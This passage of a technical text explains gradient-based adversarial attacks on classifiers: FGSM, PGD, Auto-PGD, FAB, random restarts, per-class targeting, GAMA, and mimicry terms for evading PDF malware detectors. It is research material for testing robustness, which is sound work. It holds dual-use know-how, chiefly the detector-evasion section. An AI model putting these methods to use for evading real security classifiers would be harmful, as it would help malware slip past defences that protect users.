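Suppose a two-class model has three inputs and the score $2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3$ plus a constant. The model is right while the score is positive, and on the current input the score is 0.6. The attacker wants to lower the score, so the objective is minus the score, with gradient $(-2, 1, -0.5)$. With an L-infinity budget of 0.2, the best change is $(-0.2, 0.2, -0.2)$. It lowers the score by 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7, to −0.1, and the model is wrong. With an L2 budget of 0.2, the best change is about $(-0.175, 0.087, -0.044)$. It lowers the score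 by only 0.458, to 0.142, and the model is still right. Because the score is linear, no other change of L2 size 0.2 can lower it further, so none fools the model on this input.

Under an L-infinity budget, the attacker has no reason to change the less sensitive inputs by less than the limit, so the step keeps only the signs of the gradient's entries and discards their sizes. If the attacker instead kept the proportions and scaled the gradient until its largest entry had size 0.2, the change would be $(-0.2, 0.1, -0.05)$, which would lower the score by 0.525 and leave the model's answer correct.

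The gain from the sign step grows with the number of inputs. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains that if a linear score has $n$ weights of average size $m$, the step changes the score by $\varepsilon m n$, although no input moves by more than $\varepsilon$. With 784 pixels, $m = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the change is 7.84. If the signs are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and for weights of equal size the typical change is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{784} = 28$. This helps explain why noise causes far fewer errors than a search.

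### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy applied this single step to neural networks and called it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs one gradient computation per image. For logistic regression, a linear two-class model, it finds the exact optimum. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, it produced an error rate of 99.9 percent on a linear softmax classifier and 89.4 percent on a neural network. Goodfellow and colleagues also used FGSM for adversarial training, which reduced the same kind of network's error rate under FGSM to 17.9 percent. A search with more steps might find many more errors.

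A single step can fail because the gradient describes the objective only near the point where the program computed it. Suppose a pixel has the value 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and the objective as a function of the pixel's value $v$ is $-(v-103)^2$, which peaks at 103. The gradient at 100 is positive, so with a budget of 8 FGSM moves the pixel to 108, where the objective is lower than at the start. A search with small steps would have turned back near 103. In a network, the pixels also affect each other's gradients, so the right direction for one pixel can change as the others move.

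### Projected gradient descent

PGD takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each. It runs as follows:

1. Start from the original image or from a random point in the allowed set.
2. Run the model forwards and backwards to get the gradient at the current point.
3. Move by the step size $\alpha$ in the best direction for the norm: $\alpha$ times the sign of the gradient for L-infinity, $\alpha$ times the normalised gradient for L2.
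4. Project the result back into the budget. For L-infinity, any pixel further than $\varepsilon$ from its original value goes back to the edge of its range. For L2, if the whole change is longer than $\varepsilon$, shrink it to that length.
5. Clip any pixel that has left the valid range from 0 to 1.
6. Check the model's answer and stop if it is wrong. Otherwise keep the point if its objective is the highest so far, and return to item 2 until the steps run out.

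For L-infinity, Mądry and colleagues write the update as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

where $\Pi$ stands for the projection, here with the clipping included.

With steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, the earlier pixel with value 100 may range from 92 to 108. If its gradient is positive at every step, the first four steps take it to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The fifth takes it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient turns negative after the second step, the pixel goes to 102, 104, 102, 100 and 98. A pixel that starts at 250 and has a positive gradient goes to 252 and 254, and then clipping holds it at 255, although the budget would allow 258.

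The check for success in the last item is easy to leave out. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) report in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that the PGD code in three common libraries doesn't check for success during the run. A run can then pass through an adversarial input and end at one that isn't adversarial. This is a real risk with cross-entropy, because a later point can have a higher loss and still be classified correctly.

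Carlini and Wagner avoided clipping by writing each pixel as $\tfrac12(\tanh w + 1)$ and searching over $w$. This change of variables doesn't seem to help in general. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) split known attacks into interchangeable parts, recombined them into 576 attacks and ran these on seven datasets. The change of variables did worse in all 86 of their statistically significant comparisons involving it.

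### Step size and number of steps

With a step of $\varepsilon/4$, a pixel needs four steps to move from its original value to the edge of its range, and eight to cross from one edge to the other. The number of steps must also allow for changes of direction. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses a typical setting of 20 steps of $\varepsilon/4$, enough for a pixel to travel five times the budget.

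PGD can be weaker than FGSM, the single-step attack it is meant to improve on, if its steps add up to too short a distance. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), which tests cybersecurity classifiers on tabular data, PGD with steps of 0.01 did less damage than FGSM on both datasets. Larger steps made PGD steadily stronger, and it overtook FGSM at step sizes of 0.05 and above. Most of this effect is simple arithmetic, since ten steps of 0.01 can move an input by at most 0.1, a third of a budget of 0.3, whatever the data. The paper instead attributes the effect to the data being tabular and standardised. It recommends a step equal to the budget divided by the number of steps, but an input then reaches the edge of the budget only if every step goes in the same direction.

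A fixed step can also be too large for the search to settle on a maximum. The pixel whose objective peaks at 103 moves from 100 to 102 and then to 104, where the gradient is negative, so it returns to 102 and alternates between 102 and 104 for the rest of the run. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) states that taking the sign is the same as dividing each gradient entry by its own size, and that this rule can fail to converge even on convex problems, the easy case in optimisation. The paper instead divides by the accumulated size of all gradients so far, as in an older method called AdaGrad. For the example pixel, the first step is the same but later steps shrink, and the value goes to 102, 102.6 and then 102.9.

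Other researchers scale the gradient instead of taking its sign. According to *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey, scaled gradients are better than signed ones at producing images that also fool other models, which is a different aim from testing one model with known weights. For a single step under an L-infinity budget, the sign is the better choice by the linear calculation, so the argument for keeping gradient sizes depends on their effect over many steps.

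Running PGD for more steps often adds little to the loss. In 20 runs on the same image, Mądry and colleagues saw the cross-entropy level off after a small number of steps. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran 1,000 steps with each of seven step sizes between $\varepsilon/100$ and $2\varepsilon$. The loss levelled off early except at extremely small step sizes, which didn't reach a higher final loss. Croce and Hein conclude that the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

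The result also depends on whether the search starts from the clean input or a random point near it. A clean start makes the run repeatable, but if the model is deterministic, a second run finds nothing new. Random starts make restarts worthwhile. Sheatsley and colleagues found random starts better in only 51 of 83 significant comparisons, and clean starts did better in about 90 percent of the comparisons on adversarially trained malware detectors. When the budget limits how many inputs can change, a random start uses up most of it before the search begins.

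### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD (APGD) so that the tester has to choose only the number of steps. The search starts with a step of $2\varepsilon$, long enough to move a pixel across its whole allowed range, and halves the step when progress slows.

Each update includes momentum, which carries over part of the previous move. Let $z$ be the point that an ordinary PGD step from $x^t$ would reach. APGD goes to

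$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + 0.75\,(z - x^t) + 0.25\,(x^t - x^{t-1})\Big)$$

If a pixel has just moved down by 2 and the new step would move it up by 2, the pixel moves up by 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. Momentum therefore reduces the back-and-forth movement that occurs with a fixed step.

The halving happens only at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, the published formula puts them at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The gaps shrink because the early, long steps are for exploring the allowed set and the later, short ones for climbing the best hill found. At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step if either of two things is true:

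- Fewer than 75 percent of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the objective.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best value found hasn't improved since.

At the first checkpoint, for example, the search halves the step size if fewer than 17 of the 22 steps increased the objective. After halving, it also returns to the best point so far, since short steps are most useful there. A run that halves the step size at each of the first seven checkpoints ends with a step of $\varepsilon/64$.

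Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained for L-infinity robustness. The six versions used a step size of $\varepsilon/10$, $\varepsilon/4$ or $2\varepsilon$, with or without momentum. Every method had 100 steps and five restarts. The next table gives the average robust accuracy in percent, so lower means a stronger attack. The fixed-step column shows $\varepsilon/4$ with momentum, which was most often the best of the six.

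| Objective | PGD, fixed step | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84 | 54.00 |
| Margin | 50.42 | 49.46 |
| DLR | 50.47 | 48.53 |

APGD gained between 0.8 and 1.9 points, while changing the objective from cross-entropy to the margin gained more than 4. On these models, the choice of objective mattered more than the step rule. The averages understate APGD's benefit for an individual test, because the best fixed step varied between models and a tester doesn't know it in advance. APGD beat the best of the six versions on 32 of the 43 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin and 35 with DLR. It lost mainly on defences that distort the gradient, where the huge step of $2\varepsilon$ works as a kind of informed random search.

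APGD is still in use, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) presents it as the way to solve the maximisation problem. But its advantage may not extend far beyond robust image classifiers. Sheatsley and colleagues compared optimisers on seven datasets, four of them tabular. Of 503 significant comparisons, APGD's update rule won 16 percent, plain gradient steps won 33 percent, and Adam, a standard training method that scales each input's step separately, won 50 percent. However, they scored attacks over the whole range of budgets, and this result is for models without adversarial training.

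### Runs that go in circles

Repetition like that of the pixel alternating between 102 and 104 is common. With a clean start, a fixed step of $\varepsilon/4$ and no clipping, each pixel can take nine values, from $-\varepsilon$ to $+\varepsilon$ around the original in steps of $\varepsilon/4$. The next point depends only on the current one, so a run that returns to an earlier point will repeat the same sequence forever.

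Doldo and colleagues use this to stop runs that can no longer succeed. Their program stores a short hash of every point and ends the run when a hash recurs. This gives the same result as the full run, provided that the model is deterministic and the search has no momentum. They observed cycles only on the boundary of the allowed set, where most pixels are at the edge of their range and some move back and forth. In one run on a CIFAR-10 classifier, PGD took 845 steps before it began to alternate between two points.

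The tests covered twelve adversarially robust classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 steps per image. Stopping each run once it began to cycle saved between 1.7 and 96 percent of the steps and didn't change robust accuracy. The saving was 42 to 92 percent on the five ImageNet models, but almost zero on two CIFAR-100 models, because most of their runs hadn't begun to cycle by step 1,000. When PGD succeeded, it usually took only a few steps, with a median of three on eleven of the models and two on the other. Nearly all the computing time in an ordinary evaluation therefore goes to images on which the attack fails.

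A cycle proves that this run will never succeed, but a smaller step or another starting point could still find an adversarial input for the image.

Doldo and colleagues also claim that plain PGD is often stronger than APGD, which looks doubtful. They report that a CIFAR-10 classifier by Carmon and co-authors has a robust accuracy of 69.35 percent under APGD and 62.02 percent under PGD. Croce and Hein had earlier measured 61.74 percent with APGD on the same classifier, with the same objective and budget, so Doldo and colleagues' APGD runs were probably faulty. The savings from stopping early don't depend on those runs.

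### A fixed budget or the smallest change

PGD and APGD keep the change to the input within a fixed budget. Carlini and Wagner's attack instead looks for the smallest change that succeeds, which requires a separate search for the constant $c$. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), which also looks for the smallest successful change but needs neither $c$ nor a step size.

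FAB treats the logits as linear around the current point. The decision boundary between the right class $y$ and a wrong class $l$ is then a flat surface, at a distance of

$$d = \frac{|z_l - z_y|}{\|\nabla z_l - \nabla z_y\|_q}$$

The norm in the denominator is the sum of absolute values for an L-infinity budget and the ordinary length for an L2 budget. These two quantities also gave the gains in the linear case. For the three-input model they are 3.5 and 2.29, so the boundary lies 0.6/3.5 = 0.171 away in L-infinity and 0.6/2.29 = 0.262 away in L2. A budget of 0.2 was therefore enough in L-infinity but too small in L2.

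FAB picks the wrong class with the nearest boundary and moves to that boundary or slightly beyond it. It calculates this step partly from the current point and partly from the original image, to avoid drifting away from the original. If the model's answer is now wrong, FAB records the change, moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and searches from there for a smaller change.

One run of a smallest-change search covers every budget. If the smallest changes found for four images measure 2/255, 5/255, 9/255 and 20/255, the measured adversarial error is 25 percent at a budget of 4/255, 50 percent at 8/255 and 75 percent at 16/255. PGD would need three runs, one for each budget. A smallest-change search is therefore better when nobody has fixed a budget, or when the tester wants to know how robustness declines as the budget grows. The sizes it finds are only upper limits, since a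 smaller successful change may exist.

A fixed-budget search suits adversarial training, which needs one strong input per image at a known budget, and comparisons between models at an agreed budget. It is also the safer choice for defences with random components. Croce and Hein left FAB out of their tests on randomised models because the inputs it finds lie so close to the decision boundary that slight variation in the model would make them fail. On 49 deterministic models, FAB was also less dependable than APGD with a targeted DLR objective. The robust accuracy measured with FAB was up to 59 points above that of the best attack, while the gap for APGD was never more than 12 points. FAB was stronger on a few models, though.

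### A published attack with too small a step

Poor attack settings can make a weak defence look useful. *Median Temporal Ensembling* (Jiang, 2026) reports a case involving policies that turn camera images into movements of a simulated robot arm. A published attack places a patch in the scene and uses gradient steps to choose the patch's pixels so that the arm fails its task. Jiang first reproduced the attack at its stated step size of 0.0001, then raised the step size while keeping the amount of training and the limit on the change the same.

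The table shows how often the arm put a can into a bin, over 200 attempts per entry. Without an attack, the undefended policy succeeded 98.5 percent of the time. The defence retrains the part of the model that processes images, so that the patch affects it less. The last column shows the share of the damage that the defence undoes.

| Step size | Undefended | Defended | Damage undone |
|---|---|---|---|
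| 0.0001 (published) | 18.5% | 54.0% | 44.4% |
| 0.0005 | 3.0% | 12.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.0015 | 3.0% | 10.0% | 7.3% |
| 0.005 | 2.5% | 9.5% | 7.3% |

The attack kept improving until the step was five times the published size. At the published step, the defence seems to undo almost half the damage, but at the larger steps it seems to undo less than a tenth. On a second task, fitting a square nut onto a peg, the share of the damage undone fell from 43.8 to 25.8 percent.

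Jiang attributes the collapse to the sign step. The defence had cut the size of the gradient to about 11 percent of its former value on the can task, but left its direction roughly the same. Since the sign discards size, the attack still took full steps. This explains why smaller gradients gave no lasting protection, but it can't fully explain the collapse, because the attack at the published setting also used sign steps. More likely, steps of 0.0001 didn't move the patch far enough in the time allowed. The study has one author and used only simulated robots, but only the step size changed between the rows, so the comparison isolates its effect.

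Jiang chose the number of steps for a separate attack, which alters individual camera images, in the same way, by raising it until the attack stopped improving. The undefended policy's success rate was 78 percent after 50 steps, 56 percent after 200 and 64 percent after 500. The rise at 500 steps is probably noise, since repeating one test of 50 attempts changed its result by 8 points. Jiang settled on 200 steps.

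## How local maxima limit the search and what gets past them

Gradient ascent only moves uphill, so a run that reaches a local maximum stays there, even if the allowed set contains an adversarial input elsewhere. A model with one input and three classes is enough to show the problem. Suppose the tester may change the input by any amount $d$ between −1 and 1, and the logits are

$$z_{\text{right}} = 2, \qquad z_A = 1 - 0.9d, \qquad z_B = 0.5 + 2d$$

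| $d$ | Logit of A | Logit of B | Margin | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.9 | −1.5 | −0.1 | 0.66 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.03 |

At $d = 0$ the strongest wrong class is A, and its logit grows as $d$ falls. A search on the margin therefore decreases $d$ until it reaches $d = -1$, where the margin is −0.1 and the model still classifies the input correctly. The adversarial input is in the other direction, at $d = 1$.

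Cross-entropy succeeds from the same starting point. Its slope depends on both wrong classes, and at $d = 0$ it is $2 \times 0.14 - 0.9 \times 0.23$, or about 0.07. The slope is positive because B's logit changes more than twice as fast as A's, so the search moves right and ends at $d = 1$. Consistency only concerns the highest point and doesn't help the search get there, so the margin can be a consistent objective and still be harder to climb than cross-entropy, as it is here.

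A random start can also get past the trap. The margin is lowest at $d = 0.17$, where A and B tie. Runs that start to the right of this point end at $d = 1$, and runs that start to the left end at $d = -1$. A uniformly random start therefore succeeds with probability 0.41. (Cross-entropy has a valley too, at $d = -0.10$, so with a random start it succeeds only 55 percent of the time.)

### How many starts are enough

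Random restarts are an old remedy. Sheatsley and colleagues mention their use in k-means clustering and in hill climbing. If one random start succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $R$ independent starts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^R$$

In the example, at least one of five starts succeeds with probability 0.93. The number of starts needed grows quickly as $p$, the probability that a single start succeeds, shrinks. For a 95 percent chance of at least one success, a tester needs 6 starts if $p$ is 0.41, 299 if $p$ is 0.01 and about 30,000 if $p$ is 0.0001.

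Each image has its own $p$, and an average over images hides the ones where it is tiny. Suppose 100 images all have an adversarial input within the budget, and a random start succeeds with probability 0.5 on 90 of them and 0.001 on the other 10. One start per image breaks about 45 images. With this average rate of 45 percent, the formula predicts that ten starts per image will break 99.7 images, but they will really break about 90. Ten more starts per image add only about 0.2 of an image, so the measured adversarial error seems to have settled at 90 percent, although the true value is 100 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of breaking any one of the 10 harder images, the tester would need about 3,000 starts on it.

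### 100,000 starts per image

Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters on real networks, both ordinary and adversarially trained. They took five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, and ran PGD on the cross-entropy from 100,000 uniformly random points around each image, running each attack until the loss stopped rising.

For each image and network, the final losses were close together, with no outliers, and they were much lower on the adversarially trained networks. The maxima were far apart, at about the distance expected between two random points in the allowed set, and the changes that produced them were nearly at right angles to each other. Along the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. The allowed set therefore contained many separate maxima with similar losses. Some of the adversarial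 changes pointed partly against the gradient at the clean image, so a search that only follows that gradient would miss them.

From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input will find much better maxima than PGD does. If so, a network trained to resist PGD would resist all such attacks. They compare this to cryptography, where a system only has to be secure against an opponent with limited computing power. They acknowledge the main caveat, that isolated maxima with a much higher loss may exist. Their evidence only suggests that such maxima are hard to find with gradients.

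The study measured losses, not how often the runs fooled the network. Runs with similar losses may not have similar success rates if those losses fall in the range where cross-entropy doesn't determine the model's answer. The sample of images was also very small. If a tenth of all images had an adversarial maximum that few starts reach, a sample of five would contain none of them 59 percent of the time. Even 100,000 starts would probably miss a maximum that only one start in a million reaches.

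### Networks on which few starts succeed

Logit pairing produced networks with a very different landscape. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed training a classifier to give similar logits to both inputs in a pair. Adversarial logit pairing matches an image with its adversarial version. Clean logit pairing uses two ordinary images, so training takes much less computation because it needs no search. A third method, logit squeezing, penalises large logits. Kannan and colleagues reported that adversarial logit pairing raised accuracy under PGD on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from 1.5 to 27.9 percent.

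Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested these methods with better settings and many more starts. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 MNIST images with an L-infinity budget of 76.5 on the scale from 0 to 255. Mosbach and colleagues trained their own networks for the low-compute methods because Kannan and colleagues hadn't released theirs.

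| Training method | 40 steps of 2.55, 1 start | 200 steps of 50, 1 start | 200 steps of 50, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The first column uses common default settings. For logit squeezing, using more and larger steps lowered accuracy under attack by 31.6 points, and adding extra starts lowered it by another 34.0. The same changes lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 2.5 and 4.7 points. The two methods that need little compute had therefore made adversarial inputs harder to find without removing many of them, which Mosbach and colleagues class as gradient masking.

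They also plotted the final losses of 10,000 runs for single images on the network with clean logit pairing. On some images, the loss rose high enough to guarantee an error only if the run had a good starting point. With a single start, the network still classified 29.1 percent of images correctly. If every image had the same chance $p$ of a run succeeding, ten starts would have reduced that to practically none. Finding the images with a small $p$ took far more computation than the default attack. An image on which every run failed took 2 million gradient computations, compared with 40 at the default settings.

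Restarts mattered less on other data. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16, the accuracy of the logit-squeezing network fell from 27.0 to 7.0 percent with better step settings and then to 1.7 percent with 100 starts. The accuracy of a network that Kannan and colleagues released for Tiny ImageNet fell from 31.8 to 10.0 and then 3.6 percent under attacks with a random target class.

Adversarial logit pairing resisted attack better than the two methods that need less computation. On MNIST, a network that combined it with ordinary training kept 88.9 percent accuracy under an attack with 10,000 starts, slightly more than the adversarially trained network. But adding the pairing to full adversarial training lowered accuracy from 88.0 to 85.7 percent. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that any benefit is much smaller than Kannan and colleagues claimed, and leave open whether it comes from real robustness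 or only from making the search harder.

### One run per wrong class

In the three-class example, the margin search fails because it follows whichever wrong class is ahead at the start. The MultiTargeted method, from *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019), avoids this by giving each wrong class $t$ its own run with the objective $z_t - z_y$. The run for A ends at −0.1. The run for B starts at −1.5, below A's starting value, but climbs to 0.5 and finds the adversarial input. These two runs always succeed, whatever the starting point, while two random starts of the margin search succeed with probability 0.66.

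Gowal and colleagues prove that a separate run for each wrong class $t$, maximizing $z_t - z_y$, finds the highest margin for every linear model if the allowed set is convex, as it is for the usual L-infinity and L2 budgets. With linear logits, each difference $z_t - z_y$ is also linear, so any local maximum is a global one. The margin is the largest of these differences and can have a separate peak at each end of the allowed set. At its highest point, the margin equals the difference for one of the wrong classes, and the run for that class reaches a point at least as high. With $K$ classes, $K-1$ runs are therefore enough.

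They also simulated a million random linear classifiers with one input and three classes. When an adversarial change existed, PGD on the margin with two random starts found one 96.16 percent of the time. When only one of the two wrong classes was reachable, as in the example, the rate was 92.39 percent. Good classifiers tend to have few reachable wrong classes, so this failure is more common on the models that testers care about most.

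The proof doesn't cover neural networks, because their logits aren't linear in the input. Gowal and colleagues expect the method to work well on adversarially trained networks, which often behave almost linearly near an image. The table compares accuracy under this method and under plain PGD, using the same amount of computation for both. On an image that resists attack, each method uses 1.8 million gradient computations in the MNIST row and 180,000 in the other two.

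| Network | Budget (L-infinity) | Plain PGD | One run per wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 88.21% | 88.43% |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| Zhang and co-authors, CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 53.70% | 53.07% |

The gains on CIFAR-10 are small but probably real, since Gowal and colleagues tuned plain PGD for each network and used fixed settings for their method. On four CIFAR-10 networks, plain PGD soon stopped improving with more starts. On Mądry and colleagues' network, one start per wrong class did better than hundreds of plain starts. The restart formula predicts this if the remaining images have a tiny $p$ on the margin. On MNIST, plain PGD did better than their method. Gowal and colleagues found that the MNIST network is neither smooth nor nearly linear around its images, so using many starts matters more than the choice of objective.

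The method can also change which of two models looks more robust. Xie and co-authors had trained two ImageNet networks, one with extra layers meant to remove noise from the internal features. Under plain PGD the network with these layers looked more robust, but under the targeted runs the two were about equal. (Xie and co-authors had tested attacks with a random target class, so this doesn't necessarily contradict their own results.)

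A complete test on ImageNet would need 999 runs per image, one for each wrong class, so Gowal and colleagues targeted only those with the highest logits. Two targets were already enough to beat plain PGD with the same amount of computation. But the guarantee for linear models no longer holds when some classes are skipped. In the three-class example, a tester who targeted only the highest-ranked wrong class at $d = 0$ would choose A and fail.

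### Starting points that spread out the logits

A random starting point may differ from the clean image in every pixel and still leave the logits almost unchanged, because the effects of the random changes largely cancel. In *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) found that the logits at two uniformly random starts were 0.38 apart on average for a robust CIFAR-10 network. Random restarts may therefore lead PGD to the same few local maxima repeatedly.

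Their remedy is to choose starting points that have different logits:

1. Draw a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class.
2. From the original image, take two gradient steps that raise the weighted sum of the logits.
3. Start the ordinary search from the point this reaches, and draw new weights for the next start.

For example, with weights of −0.6 for cat, −0.2 for dog and 0.9 for fox, the two steps mainly raise the fox logit. The next draw may raise the dog logit instead. The average distance between the logits rose about 17-fold, to 6.41. Two ordinary PGD steps raised it only to 0.43, so the gain comes from the random weights, not the extra steps.

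Tashiro and colleagues then compared both kinds of start using equal computation, taking two steps off each PGD run to offset the two steps in the new procedure. With 20 starts per image, the new starts lowered accuracy from 46.06 to 44.45 percent on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network and from 43.5 to 42.3 percent on an ImageNet network. On MNIST, accuracy barely changed, from 90.31 to 90.21 percent. The new starts also helped Carlini and Wagner's smallest-change attack, reducing its average L2 change on ImageNet from 1.58 to 1.32.

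The saving in computing time was larger than the improvement in the attack's results. On the CIFAR-10 network, 20 runs of 20 steps lowered accuracy to 44.45 percent, slightly below the 44.51 percent that Gowal and colleagues' tuned PGD had reached with 450 times as many gradient computations. With 150 steps per run, or 3,000 gradient computations per image, accuracy fell to 44.00 percent. The targeted runs had used about 180,000 to reach 44.03 percent.

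The conjecture that no gradient-based attack does much better than PGD was roughly right for Mądry and colleagues' own networks. The best of these later searches lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from the 45.21 percent published for PGD to 44.00 percent, and the MNIST network's from 89.62 to 88.13 percent. The results for logit squeezing show that the conjecture doesn't hold for default PGD on every network, though the attack that succeeded there was also PGD, with better settings and enough starts.

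Later work has tried to choose better starting points or avoid restarts. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) begins with random weights. For each class, it adds up the weights that led to adversarial inputs and uses the signs of the totals to guide later starts. This should help most on images that fail in the same way as earlier ones. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) instead steps along the sign of a conjugate gradient, which combines the current gradient with earlier moves. This spreads out the logits within a single run.

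### Changing the objective during the run

A search can also start on an objective that is easier to climb and return to the margin later. SDM, the staged attack described earlier, is a recent example. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, make the change gradual. Their attack, GAMA, maximises

$$\max_{j \neq y} p_j(x') - p_y(x') + \lambda\,\|p(x') - p(x)\|_2^2$$

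where $p(x)$ is the list of class probabilities on the clean image $x$ and $p(x')$ is the list on the changed one. The first two terms are the margin, measured in probabilities. The last term rewards any move away from the clean image's probabilities, whichever class gains. Its weight $\lambda$ shrinks steadily to zero during the run, so the search finishes on the margin alone.

Sriramanan and colleagues illustrate the idea with the function

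$$1 - x(x-2)(x+1)^2$$

A search that starts at $x = -2$ stops at a local maximum at $x = -1$, where the value is 1. The highest value is 5.85, at $x = 1.37$, beyond a shallow dip. Adding $\lambda(x+2)^2$ to the objective with $\lambda = 1$ removes the dip, so the search continues to about $x = 1.70$. As $\lambda$ falls to zero, the peak moves back to 1.37 and the search follows it.

The next table shows the accuracy of four robust CIFAR-10 networks under an L-infinity budget of 8/255 (0.031 for Zhang and co-authors' network). Each run has 100 steps. The last two columns use five runs, one for each of the five highest-ranked wrong classes.

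| Network | PGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | GAMA | Five targets | GAMA, five targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and co-authors | 61.86% | 60.85% | 59.81% | 59.86% | 59.56% |
| Wang and co-authors | 62.63% | 58.98% | 57.19% | 56.80% | 56.54% |
| Zhang and co-authors | 55.60% | 54.18% | 53.29% | 53.32% | 53.09% |
| ResNet-50, trained with PGD | 53.49% | 53.03% | 50.04% | 49.76% | 49.41% |

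On all ten networks in the full comparison, one GAMA run came within 0.4 points of the five targeted runs, with a fifth of the computation. Four more random starts improved GAMA by less than 0.4 points. GAMA's developers ran these tests themselves, and part of the gain over PGD comes from replacing cross-entropy with the margin. But GAMA also beat APGD with DLR on all ten networks, by 0.9 to 3.1 points.

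For runs of only ten steps, Sriramanan and colleagues recommend a version of their attack that replaces the PGD step with a Frank-Wolfe step. This step moves the current change part of the way towards the corner of the budget given by the signs of the gradient. The result always stays within the budget, so it needs no projection, and early moves can be long.

Sriramanan and colleagues found that the margin worked better when computed from probabilities than from logits. Carlini and Wagner had found the opposite in 2016, on an ordinary network whose probabilities hardly changed near the clean image. The network in the newer test was trained to resist attacks, and such networks tend to give less extreme probabilities. This may explain the difference, though Sriramanan and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

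GAMA's extra term can reinforce a bad start. In the three-class example, the probability margin at $d = 0$ also favours A, so the first step goes left. The extra term then grows as $d$ falls, which pushes the search further towards the failed point at $d = -1$. GAMA's random start helps with this.

Switching between standard objectives also helps the search get past local maxima. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) uses two or three objectives, one after another, within the same PGD run. Among single objectives, the margin was the most reliable on average, but on some models it did worse than cross-entropy. Alternating cross-entropy with the margin lowered robust accuracy by 1.05 points on average compared with the single-objective versions, and alternating cross-entropy with DLR lowered it by 1.39 points. In the three-class example, a run that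 began with cross-entropy would move right past the valley, and switching to the margin would then take it to the adversarial input.

### Staying close to real data

The early search against PDF malware detectors, which lowers a maliciousness score $g(x)$, can get stuck for a different reason. Biggio and colleagues explain that training does little to shape $g$ where there are almost no training examples. The score can be flat there but still positive, so the search stalls while the detector still flags the file.

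They added a term that draws the search towards legitimate files:

$$\min_x \; g(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i} k\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right)$$

The sum runs over $n$ known legitimate files $x_i$. The function $k$ is large when $x$ is close to $x_i$ and falls towards zero with distance, at a rate set by the width $h$, so the sum estimates how densely legitimate files lie around $x$. This term can still provide a direction in a flat region, where the gradient of $g$ is close to zero. Biggio and colleagues call the term mimicry, after attacks that disguise malicious network traffic as normal traffic.

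The term only has an effect if it is large enough compared with $g$. Its gradient scales with $1/(nh)$, so Biggio and colleagues advise choosing $\lambda$ so that $\lambda/(nh)$ is at least comparable to the range of $g$.

With the mimicry term, the search no longer takes the most direct route to a low score, so it may need more changes to the file to reach the same score. The combined objective is also inconsistent, because its best point can be a file that closely resembles legitimate ones but still has a positive score. Unlike in GAMA, the extra term's weight doesn't shrink to zero during the run.

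According to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, attacks on neural networks had little success without mimicry, but were highly successful with it when the attacker had complete knowledge of the detector. Attacks on support vector machines succeeded with or without mimicry, after as few as five changes.

Support vector machines can be hard to search too. Their popular radial kernel measures how similar two inputs are, and a precision parameter sets how quickly the similarity falls with distance. Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, found that the success rate of gradient-descent attacks changes abruptly at a certain precision. With a suitably less smooth kernel, the classifier resisted these attacks without losing accuracy on ordinary inputs. This is evidence of robustness only to gradient descent, and Rubinstein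 also proposes a different search for adversarial inputs, based on quotients of gradients.

### Maxima close to the clean input

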